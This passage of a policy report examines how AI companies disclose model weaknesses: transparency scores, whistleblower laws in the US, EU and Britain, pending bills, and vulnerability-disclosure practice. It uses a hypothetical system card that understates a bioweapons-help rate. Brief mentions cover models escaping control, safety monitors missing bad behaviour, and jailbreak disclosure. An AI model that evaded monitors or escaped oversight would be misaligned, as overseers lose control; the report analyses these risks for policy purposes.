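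The average score was just under 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle group, which averaged 36. Among the largest companies, Meta's score fell the most, from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI. Companies tended to publish risk test results but gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Such overlap may inflate a model's scores.

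The fall from 58 to 41 is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers rewrote most of the indicators. Only nine stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Suppose that companies had been exactly as open as before and had earned 58% of the points on the 45 indicators with a predecessor:

0.58 × 45 ≈ 26 points

The companies would then need 15 points from the 55 new indicators, or about 27%, to reach an average of 41. That is quite plausible, since the researchers deliberately set stricter standards and asked about subjects that companies had never had to report on. The mix of companies also changed, so the whole fall could in principle come from the changes in the indicators and in which companies were scored.

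It probably doesn't, because some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Scores also depend on companies' effort. Those that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, and the companies gained nearly ten points on average by responding to their first scores.

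A more basic limit, for the question of employment, is that the index measures only disclosure that the company approved. If an employee leaked a failure rate to a newspaper, the company's score would not rise. Many of the indicators, such as water use and the organisation chart, have nothing to do with weaknesses. The hypothetical company whose system card gives a rate of 2% when the true rate is 6% would probably earn the point for publishing a risk evaluation, because companies earn it by publishing results and the scorers have no way of knowing that a figure is wrong.

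### Which safety topics company papers cover

Research papers depend more on individual researchers' choices. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, misinformation and hallucination (a model's confident false statements). When a paper had authors from several institutions, they counted a share of it toward each institution.

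The researchers found that only 4% of the companies' papers covered these high-risk topics, compared with 6% of the universities'. They believe commercial incentives steer company researchers towards testing models before release and away from studying the harm products do once people use them. They added that companies hold the best data on those harms and have the least reason to study them publicly.

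The gap looks different when each topic's count is expressed as a share of all papers, 1,527 from the companies and 3,578 from the universities.

| Topic | Company papers | Share of all company papers | University papers | Share of all university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
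| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Effects on behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |

Relative to their output, company researchers wrote about false answers twice as often as academics did. The two groups wrote about flattery and persuasion at about the same rate. Company researchers wrote less about misinformation, medicine and finance, but universities have whole departments of specialists in these subjects, so the gap could reflect expertise more than fear of the employer. Companies also gave a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability, 16% compared with 12% for academics. These figures don't fit well with the idea that companies steer researchers away from every awkward subject.

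These findings don't rule out suppression either. A paper may propose a way to reduce hallucination without reporting how often the company's own product hallucinates, and a keyword search can't separate it from one that does. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, where companies publish many of their most damaging figures. Their data cover only papers that researchers wrote and, at companies, that the employer allowed, so the data can't show why a paper is missing.

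### Asking the staff

Asking researchers whether they are holding back would be more direct, but there is little published evidence of this kind. The transparency index includes an indicator for whistleblower protection, but a company gets the point for disclosing a policy, whether or not its employees have read it or trust it. A quarter of the software practitioners in *Who Speaks for Ethics?* did not feel empowered to intervene, which suggests that the difference between disclosing a policy and having employees who trust it could be large. However, few of them can have been researchers at the leading AI companies.

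Such surveys are also easy to do badly. METR thought that Anthropic's survey of its staff's use of AI provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, its framing and the way it divided the possible answers. That survey was only about productivity. A question such as "Do you know of a weakness that the public should hear about and that you feel unable to disclose?" is much more sensitive, and an employee who had just watched three colleagues lose their jobs might not believe a promise of anonymity.

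Statisticians have a method for this called randomised response. Each employee tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer honestly, so no single "yes" incriminates anybody. Suppose that 200 employees take part and 120 say "yes". About 100 of them will have said "yes" because they tossed heads, which leaves about 20 honest "yes" answers among the other 100, or about 20%.

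The method is imprecise. With 200 people, the true figure could easily be 14 percentage points higher or lower. It also relies on people following the instructions, and some would refuse to say "yes" at all. But it would measure disclosures that researchers wanted to make and did not, which the index and the studies of papers cannot do. An outside body would have to run it, and would need the company's cooperation or another way to reach its staff.

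### What sponsorship does to other research

Other fields have had longer to study whether the source of researchers' money affects their findings. Some recent evidence concerns social media, and some social media companies also develop AI. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman et al., 2026) examined papers in leading journals and found that about half had authors with ties to the industry through funding, collaboration or employment. Most of those papers did not disclose the ties. Research with ties was less likely to focus on the effects of the platforms' large-scale features. This finding concerns the choice of topics and has the same weakness as the study of AI papers, because researchers interested in different questions may seek out different partners.

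Medicine offers better evidence on results. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that had compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. They expressed the differences as risk ratios, where 1 means no difference:

- Sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37).
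- They reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51).
- For results on harm the ratio was 1.37, but the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so there may be no difference or a large one in either direction.

If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, the first ratio implies that about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. That bias is real but not overwhelming, and many sponsored studies still come out against the sponsor. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard measures of quality, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping participants and researchers from knowing who received which treatment. The bias presumably enters elsewhere, for example when researchers choose a weak treatment for comparison or when someone decides which results to publish.

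These numbers do not transfer directly to AI. The Cochrane review compares many studies of similar products under different sponsors, often written by academics whom the company paid for one project. An AI researcher depends on the company for a whole salary and a large block of shares, which might make the bias worse. But an AI company can gain from publishing its own model's faults if this persuades governments and customers that it is responsible, whereas a drug company gains little from advertising a side effect. The review is also least certain about harms, which are the closest medical equivalent to weaknesses in an AI product.

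Medicine also has a way to find unpublished results. Companies seeking approval for a drug in the United States must submit their trials, including the disappointing ones, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials with what medical journals had published. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 were unpublished, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and only three were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment.

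A reader of the journals alone would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the true figure was 51%. Each published paper might still have looked respectable. AI has no comparable public list of safety tests, compiled before the results are known, so nobody outside the companies can check their system cards for omitted tests in the same way.

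## Which disclosures the law protects

A researcher whose company will not publish a weakness can sometimes report it under a whistleblower law. Most of these laws protect employees who tell an authority that their employer has broken the law. But many weaknesses in AI products are legal, and telling an authority does not inform the public. These laws may therefore not protect a researcher who publicly posts a confidential failure rate, even if it is accurate.

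The law can forbid an employer to punish a researcher for a disclosure, and it can stop the employer from suing the researcher for breaking a contract or revealing a trade secret. Some statutes provide only one of these protections, so a researcher who is protected from a lawsuit may still lose a job and $3 million in unvested equity.

### California's AI law

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based in California, so the state's laws affect many of the researchers concerned. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, or intend to. Its whistleblower section protects reports on two subjects.

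One kind of disclosure that SB 53 protects is about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. A chatbot that encouraged 100 people to kill themselves would probably not meet this definition, because each death would be a separate incident.

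SB 53 also protects reports that a company has broken the law's own rules, and this protection is more useful to a researcher who has found a wrong test result. One of those rules forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the invented company's system card gives 2% as the rate at which the model helps with biological weapons, a researcher who reports that the true rate is 6% needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken this rule, and does not have to show that 50 people might die. SB 53 excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which might cover a company that tested an earlier version by mistake. That excuse gets weaker once managers know the true figure and leave the card unchanged.

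SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. Most safety testers would presumably qualify, but a product engineer who came across such a risk by accident would have to rely on older laws. The definition does not mention former employees or contractors.

SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues in similar roles who have the authority to investigate. The list does not include newspapers, the public, or outside safety organisations such as METR. The law would therefore not directly protect what OpenAI's three dismissed researchers told outside safety organisations.

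Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except anyone a report accuses. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. When deciding whether to temporarily block a dismissal, courts must consider the dismissal's chilling effect on colleagues.

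But the public may learn very little from a protected report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly summary, but it will be anonymised and aggregated and will leave out trade secrets. The attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for each false statement, and a lawsuit would put some of the facts on record. Without a lawsuit, readers of the system card might learn only that someone at an unnamed company had made a report.

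In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) credits the law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell staff their rights. Anthropic supported the bill, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet wanted amendments. These positions were on the whole bill, which is mostly about safety plans and incident reports.

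### Older state laws

California's general whistleblower rule (*CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, Justia, 2024) protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of state or federal law to a government agency or a manager, even if the breach poses no catastrophic risk. If the invented company's test measured false medical advice, SB 53 would not apply, but a researcher could still report under § 1102.5 that the card misled customers in breach of consumer law.

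But the older rule has a large exception for trade secrets. Subdivision (g) of *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* lets employers enforce policies that protect trade secret information and punish employees who break them. An archived state guide, *Who is a “Whistleblower”?*, says that California law does not protect private employees whose disclosures reveal a trade secret. SB 53's whistleblower section has no such exception, so a safety tester who must describe a secret training method to explain a danger is better off under the newer law.

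California also lets employees disclose their working conditions, and the rule in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code* (2026) does not restrict whom they may tell. A tester might argue that "we had one week to do two months' work" describes working conditions. The company would probably answer that its testing schedule is proprietary information, which the rule excludes. At best, the rule protects a few disclosures about how testing is done, and it would be unlikely to cover a product's failure rate.

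New York is unusual because it protects some reports of practices that are dangerous but legal. Since 2022, its labour law has covered current and former employees and independent contractors who report a practice they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They may tell a supervisor or a public body, but normally have to try to alert the employer before going to the public body. Sayidali and colleagues, who advocate stronger protection for AI whistleblowers, note that most other states protect only reports of lawbreaking. An AI researcher in New York may therefore have rights that a colleague in San Francisco lacks, though neither could rely on these laws to post their findings online.

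### Federal law in the United States

A 2016 federal law gives people immunity from trade secret claims if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity could protect a researcher who tells the Federal Trade Commission that a system card deceives customers, but not one who reports a danger that breaks no law. It doesn't prevent an employer from firing the researcher, and the Commission's own statute doesn't prohibit retaliation.

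Securities law protects disclosure more strongly. A 2011 SEC rule forbids anyone from impeding a person from telling the agency about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's exit papers relied on this rule, which also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 to settle SEC charges that its separation agreements made departing staff waive whistleblower awards, much as OpenAI's release did.

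The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the SEC's whistleblower awards, which are worth 10% to 30% of the money collected when the SEC imposes penalties of more than $1 million. It also entitles employees who suffer retaliation to double back pay. The Supreme Court decided in 2018 that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so it would not cover a researcher who told only a manager.

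The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects reports to managers, federal agencies and members of Congress. It applies to companies whose shares are registered with the SEC or that must file regular reports with it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* points out that the act may cover staff of listed companies with AI products if their disclosures involve fraud on shareholders or a breach of SEC rules.

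OpenAI and Anthropic both prepared to list their shares in 2026. A listing would give their staff the legal protections that staff at Google, Meta and Microsoft already have, but only for disclosing problems that could mislead investors or amount to certain other kinds of fraud. One wrong figure among hundreds in a system card might not matter to an investor. A researcher who disclosed the error would have a much better case for protection if the company had repeated the figure in a share prospectus as evidence that its main product was safe.

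Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect leaks to the press, at least on the West Coast. In 2011 the federal appeals court for the region upheld Boeing's dismissal of two auditors who had given a Seattle newspaper information about the company's internal controls. The court noted that Congress had listed who could receive a protected report and had not included the media.

A less familiar law may protect staff who report dangers that break no law. It bars federal contractors from punishing employees who tell Congress, certain officials or a responsible manager about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Their staff might therefore have had a right to report some weaknesses that broke no law, although a court could require a closer connection between the danger and the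 contract. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to protect contractors' employees from retaliation ordered by a federal employee (Congressional Record, 2026).

Government employees have better protection than any of these people. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told the Washington Post in 2003 that moving officers to guard monuments had left too few to patrol a dangerous road. She lost her job and won it back in 2011. The law that protected her does not generally require employees to report to an authority first. A government safety tester could therefore have some right to tell a newspaper about a dangerous model, while a tester at the company that built it would have almost none.

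### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects some disclosures to the public. It covers reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety, consumer protection and privacy. In August 2026, the AI Act extended it to breaches of that act. It also protects former workers and contractors. The Directive applies through national laws to people who work in the EU, so a researcher in Dublin or Paris could benefit. A researcher in San Francisco who wrote to a European regulator would probably still depend on American employment law.

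A worker may go straight to a public authority without first telling the employer. Public disclosure is protected if the worker has reported to an authority and it has not taken appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. The worker can skip this step with reasonable grounds to believe that:

- the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage; or
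- reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because somebody might destroy the evidence.

The Directive also overrides confidentiality agreements and trade secret claims if the worker reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. When an employer punishes someone who has reported a breach, a court presumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

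A worker who reports to the company first may wait three months for its answer and then another three to six for the authority's, so it can take six to nine months to go public legally. A university researcher with the same result could publish within days. The legal route is still an improvement on a confidentiality agreement with no end date, but the company may have replaced the model by the time the worker can go public.

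The Directive's main limitation is that it covers only breaches of the law and conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A wrong figure in a public system card might not by itself breach any of these duties. A researcher who disclosed the error would have a stronger case if the company had also given the figure to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, or had used it to justify weaker safeguards.

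Human rights law protects slightly more disclosures. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PwC who had given a journalist clients' tax documents. The tax arrangements were legal, but the court held that disclosing lawful conduct can serve the public interest. The court weighs that interest against the harm to the employer in each case. An AI researcher could make a similar argument, but would have to risk making the disclosure before a court decided whether it was protected.

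### Britain

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 protects workers who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and reveals a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to anyone's health or safety, among other things. The danger need not be illegal or catastrophic, so a report that a model gave dangerous medical advice to a few people could qualify. The act also voids any part of a confidentiality agreement that would prevent a protected disclosure.

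The conditions become stricter as the audience widens. A worker can tell the employer on the basis of a reasonable belief, but to report to an official regulator for the subject, the worker must also believe that the information is substantially true. Britain has no single AI regulator, so a researcher might have to choose among the authorities for privacy, consumer protection and workplace safety.

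Disclosure to anybody else, including a newspaper, must also be reasonable in all the circumstances and not for personal gain. The worker must normally have told the employer or a regulator already, or have reasonable grounds to fear punishment for doing so. The conditions are easier to meet when the failure is exceptionally serious. An employment tribunal would consider whom the worker told, how serious the problem was, and what the employer had done about it.

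UK law gives researchers at Google DeepMind's London headquarters an uncertain right to go public. A tribunal decides whether a disclosure was reasonable only after it has been made, when the researcher may already have lost the job. Compensation has no upper limit, and a whistleblower can ask within seven days of dismissal for an order continuing the contract until the hearing.

### The misreported test under each law

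In the earlier example, a company's card gives 2% when the true rate is 6%. The table shows whether the law in each place would forbid retaliation against a researcher working there, assuming that the test measures help with biological weapons, the researcher works on safety, and the error looks serious enough to have broken a relevant law.

| Audience | California law | US federal law | EU law | British law |
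|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Yes | Only in some cases, such as suspected fraud at a listed company | Yes | Yes |
| METR | No | No | Usually not | If the employer's procedure allows it; otherwise the conditions for telling the public apply |
| Government | Yes | For some reports, such as suspected securities violations reported to the SEC | Yes | Yes, if the right regulator receives it |
| The public | No | No | After an authority fails to act in time, or in urgent cases | If reasonable, and normally after telling the employer or a regulator |

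Reports to METR fit awkwardly into the law almost everywhere, because METR is neither an authority nor the public. British law partly solves this by treating a report to an outsider as a report to the employer if the employer's own procedure authorises it. An AI company could name METR in such a procedure. In California, a company would have to promise in its own policies to treat reports to METR the same way.

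If the test measured false medical advice instead, the Californian researcher would lose SB 53's protection and have to rely on the general labour code, which has a trade secret exception. The British researcher's position would change much less, because a danger to one person's health is enough for protection under British law.

An American researcher's best legal way to inform the public may be through Congress. Sarbanes-Oxley and the contractor law both allow reports to members of Congress, and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate. A member could read the 6% figure aloud at a hearing. But the researcher couldn't control whether or when that happened, and the member might leave out the explanation needed to understand the figure.

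### Bills in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would create the first federal protection written for AI workers. Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with five cosponsors from both parties. MeriTalk reported that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu would lead a matching bill in the House.

The bill protects reports of violations of federal law and of failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It also protects reports of security lapses that could let somebody steal advanced AI technology. A jailbreak bypasses a model's safeguards without stealing the model, so it would not count as such a lapse, but it might qualify as a substantial and specific danger.

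Current and former employees and contractors could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people at the company with authority over them or the problem. Anyone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include getting the job back, double back pay and damages. No contract could waive these rights or require private arbitration of disputes over them.

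The phrase "substantial and specific" comes from the law that covers federal employees. In Chambers's case, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. If people send the invented company's model 10,000 requests a month of the kind the test covers, and the test reflects real use, the model gives harmful answers to 600 of them, while the card implies 200. The researcher could report that the model gives 400 more harmful answers a month to a named kind of request than the card implies, which is much more specific than saying that the company is careless.

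The wording protects reports of a *failure to respond* to a danger, so it may not cover someone who reports a newly found danger before the company has had a chance to respond. A court might well protect that report anyway, but Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

If this bill had been law, it would have protected the researcher in the example for telling managers or the government about the 6% rate, even if the researcher had found no securities violation. It would not have protected a message to METR or a public post.

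The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has moved slowly and was still in a Senate committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracker page of the same name. In June, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democratic cosponsor, had filed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. This was the proposal's best chance because Congress reliably passes that bill. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dates from December 8, but it is not yet confirmed whether it includes the whistleblower amendment.

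Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The draft uses the same figures as SB 53 to define a catastrophic risk, and has its own whistleblower protections. Trahan's office said that it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake". By replacing state rules, the draft could leave a researcher in California with stronger or weaker protections.

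In July its sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat who had helped release the June draft, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). But the Speaker, Mike Johnson, signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the November election, and President Trump had dismissed the urgency of federal rules (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). None of these bills appears to have become law.

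### Should the law protect more?

Supporters of broader protection argue that the law lags behind the technology, so an employee may see a grave danger before any legislature has banned it. LawAI, a legal research institute that favours Grassley's bill, considers protection for reports of such dangers the bill's most important feature. Senator Coons also said that technology companies know much more about these risks than outsiders do (Office of Senator Coons, 2025).

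Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face break-in to illustrate the gap. They write that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the break-in and warned a government body. They are advocates, but the laws support much of what they say. To be protected, the employee would have had to fit the warning under securities law, the contractor law or a suspected breach of some other rule, and few engineers could do this confidently without a lawyer.

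Congress has also passed similar whistleblower laws for other fields, including nuclear power and airlines, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. These precedents show that the approach is workable, but not that it would uncover many more weaknesses in AI products.

AIWI, which campaigns for AI whistleblowers, supports the bill and wants it extended beyond employees, former employees and contractors. Many other groups support it, including the National Employment Law Project and Public Knowledge, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* from the Office of Senator Grassley.

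The main objection to protecting disclosures is that they could leak secrets. An employee who misjudges a danger could give valuable designs to someone who stores them insecurely. Grassley's bill allows reports to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and few of their offices have much experience protecting the details of an AI model. SB 53 reduces this risk with a shorter list of recipients, and it also directs California's officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing a report on. A federal law could reduce the risk by setting up one secure office for reports that contain technical details, while letting employees report a failure rate without those details to any member of Congress.

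Protecting public disclosure is harder, because nobody can take back a secret once it is out. The EU protects it mainly after an authority has failed to act. An American law could adopt this rule and also limit protection to what the public needs to understand the weakness. That would cover the 6% rate but not the prompts that produced the failures. Grassley's bill has no such provisions.

Another concern is that an employee who expects a poor performance review might file a safety report to become harder to dismiss. Both SB 53 and Grassley's bill require a reasonable belief, which should exclude invented dangers but not opportunistic reports of real ones. The rule on proof can also make companies liable for dismissals they would have made anyway. Neither puts a number on "clear and convincing" evidence, but suppose a court treats it as 75% certainty. If the evidence makes it 70% likely that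 the company would have dismissed the employee without the report, the company would win under the ordinary civil standard but lose under this one. In seven out of ten such cases, it would pay for a dismissal that the report didn't cause.

That is unjust to some employers. The argument for accepting it is that the employer has nearly all the documents and can prepare for a dispute by recording its reasons early. Companies can also still discipline whistleblowers for unrelated misconduct.

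Cost is a weaker objection for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can easily afford an anonymous reporting channel. But Grassley's bill applies to companies of any size, and one lawsuit could seriously hurt a ten-person startup. Congress could reduce the penalties for small firms without removing their employees' protection.

The remedies may be too small to reassure a well-paid researcher. Suppose one earns $500,000 a year, has $3 million in unvested equity, and waits two years for a judgment without finding other work. Double back pay would come to $2 million, but the researcher would have lost $4 million in salary and equity. Reinstatement or damages might make up the difference, but the bill does not mention equity. If Congress wanted researchers to rely on the law, it could specify that successful claimants recover any shares that would have vested.

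## When secrecy is justified, and how weaknesses can still be reported

The law mostly lets AI companies decide whether to disclose a weakness to the public, and they sometimes have good reasons to wait. They may fear that publication would help attackers, help somebody build a weapon, reveal trade secrets or make staff less frank with each other. Each fear is reasonable for some weaknesses, but usually applies to only some of the details.

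### Reasons to keep a weakness secret

An attacker who reads about a working jailbreak can use it the same day, which is a strong reason to keep it secret until the company has fixed it. The same reason applies to security holes and anything else a malicious user could exploit, but not to a model's tendency to invent legal citations, which harms users without anyone attacking the model.

Secrecy also protects people less as time passes, because attackers can find the flaw themselves. Suppose they have a 2% chance of doing so each week. The chance that they know about it after *n* weeks is

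1 − 0.98^*n*

which is 22% after 12 weeks and 65% after a year. By then, secrecy is more likely to be keeping the flaw from customers than from attackers.

Some findings stay dangerous even after a fix. If a tester gets a model to write working instructions for making a nerve agent, the instructions are still dangerous after the company blocks the prompt, so it can justifiably keep them secret permanently. But it can usually admit that the model produced them, at least once it has blocked the prompt. Anthropic did something similar when it disclosed the eleven-month gap in its protection against known chemical and biological weapons.

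Trade secrets help to pay for research, since a company would presumably spend less on a training method if rivals could copy it at once. This justifies keeping methods, designs and data secret for as long as rivals could learn from them, which may be only a year or two in a fast-moving field, but it rarely justifies withholding test results. Disclosure is harder when the design is itself the weakness, as was reportedly true of OpenAI's Astra. Even then, the company could publish how often its monitors miss bad behaviour in the new model and in the old one, without explaining how it built either. OpenAI also cites national security as a reason for forbidding current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. That is a convincing reason to keep a training method secret, but it hardly justifies withholding the rate at which monitors fail.

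The argument about frankness is that people write more honestly when they don't expect their drafts to become public. Lawsuits give them another reason to hold back. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite legal scholars' warning that developers may avoid documenting risks because the record could later help to prove negligence. A company therefore has a fair claim to keep drafts, internal arguments and the names of the people involved private, perhaps for years, but not the finished result. American freedom of information law draws roughly this line for government agencies, which can withhold advice written before a decision but generally have to release the facts in it. The invented company could likewise keep its staff's arguments about the 6% failure rate private and publish the rate as soon as somebody has checked it.

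None of this justifies hiding a flaw merely because it is embarrassing. Some companies would probably run fewer tests if they had to publish every bad result, but that is a better argument for making certain tests compulsory than for letting companies withhold the results.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography relies on mathematical problems that would take far too long to solve without a secret key. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said that the weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed, and that they pose no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics.

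The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, explain their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.

The argument about attackers is unusually strong here because a patch can't fix the problem. Every organisation that uses the affected cryptography has to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own replacement to take several years and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Their announcement that a problem exists gave other organisations a reason to hurry. It also helped attackers, because people search harder for a weakness once they know there is one, but it helped them much less than publishing the method would have.

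Because of this secrecy, organisations can't tell from the statement which of their systems are most exposed, and independent cryptographers can't check the findings. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described two other attacks, one on a signature scheme called HAWK and one on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone could verify an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and checking whether it recovers the keys. For the December findings, the public has to trust the companies and the officials they briefed. The companies could prove their claim by breaking a public test problem, but that would reveal which algorithm is weak, and it wouldn't work if the attack is still too slow to carry out.

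Partial information also leaves people guessing. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets before the companies spoke.

A government may have its own motive for delay, because its intelligence agencies can use a secret flaw to read other people's messages. But in this case the US government publicly urged a faster move to the new standards three days before the companies' statement, which suggests that it put defence ahead of spying.

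On balance, the secrecy looks justified for now. Its main defect is that the companies set no date or condition for publishing the methods. They could reasonably promise to publish them once most users have switched.

We can learn much less from the case about how companies treat flaws in their own products. The weaknesses were not in either company's products, and finding them made the companies' models look impressive. The companies admitted only that those models had a dangerous capability, and they said they were adding safeguards to prevent customers from using it. There is also no sign that a researcher at either company wanted to publish more.

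### How software flaws become public

Software companies and security researchers settled on a procedure for this problem long ago. They call it coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and it usually runs as follows:

1. A researcher who finds a security hole reports it privately to the software's maker, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has taken reports since 1988.
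2. The researcher agrees to keep quiet until a deadline, often 90 days away.
3. The maker reproduces the flaw and writes a fix. If other makers' products have the same flaw, the coordinator tells them too.
4. The maker releases the fix with a public notice, and the researcher publishes the details and takes the credit.

If the maker does nothing, the researcher can publish anyway when the deadline passes. Without that threat, a company could keep a weakness secret by ignoring the report. An employee who finds the same weakness can report it to the company but cannot threaten to publish, because the confidentiality agreement has no deadline. The employee then has to wait for as long as the company likes.

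The procedure fits AI models less well, partly because their flaws may have no clean fix. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that patches for machine-learning flaws often work only partly, while costing a lot or making the system perform worse. If the invented company retrained its model and the failure rate fell from 6% to 3%, people could argue for months over whether it had fixed the flaw. A deadline that depends on a fix might never arrive, so it should run from the date of the report.

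Several companies' models may also share a flaw. If one company fixes a jailbreak and the researcher publishes it, users of the other models are exposed. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. A careful researcher has to contact each company separately and fill in a different form each time. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields.

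It is often unclear who should receive a report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, though only 8% of the developers of the underlying models lacked one. Policies accepted reports of model extraction (copying a model by querying it) 90% of the time, jailbreaks 27% of the time and hallucinations 17%.

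Hallucinations are so common that paying for each report would soon become too expensive, which may be why companies don't pay for them. But companies could still accept these reports without paying, so it's also possible that they want to hear about flaws that cost them money and not about flaws that mislead their customers.

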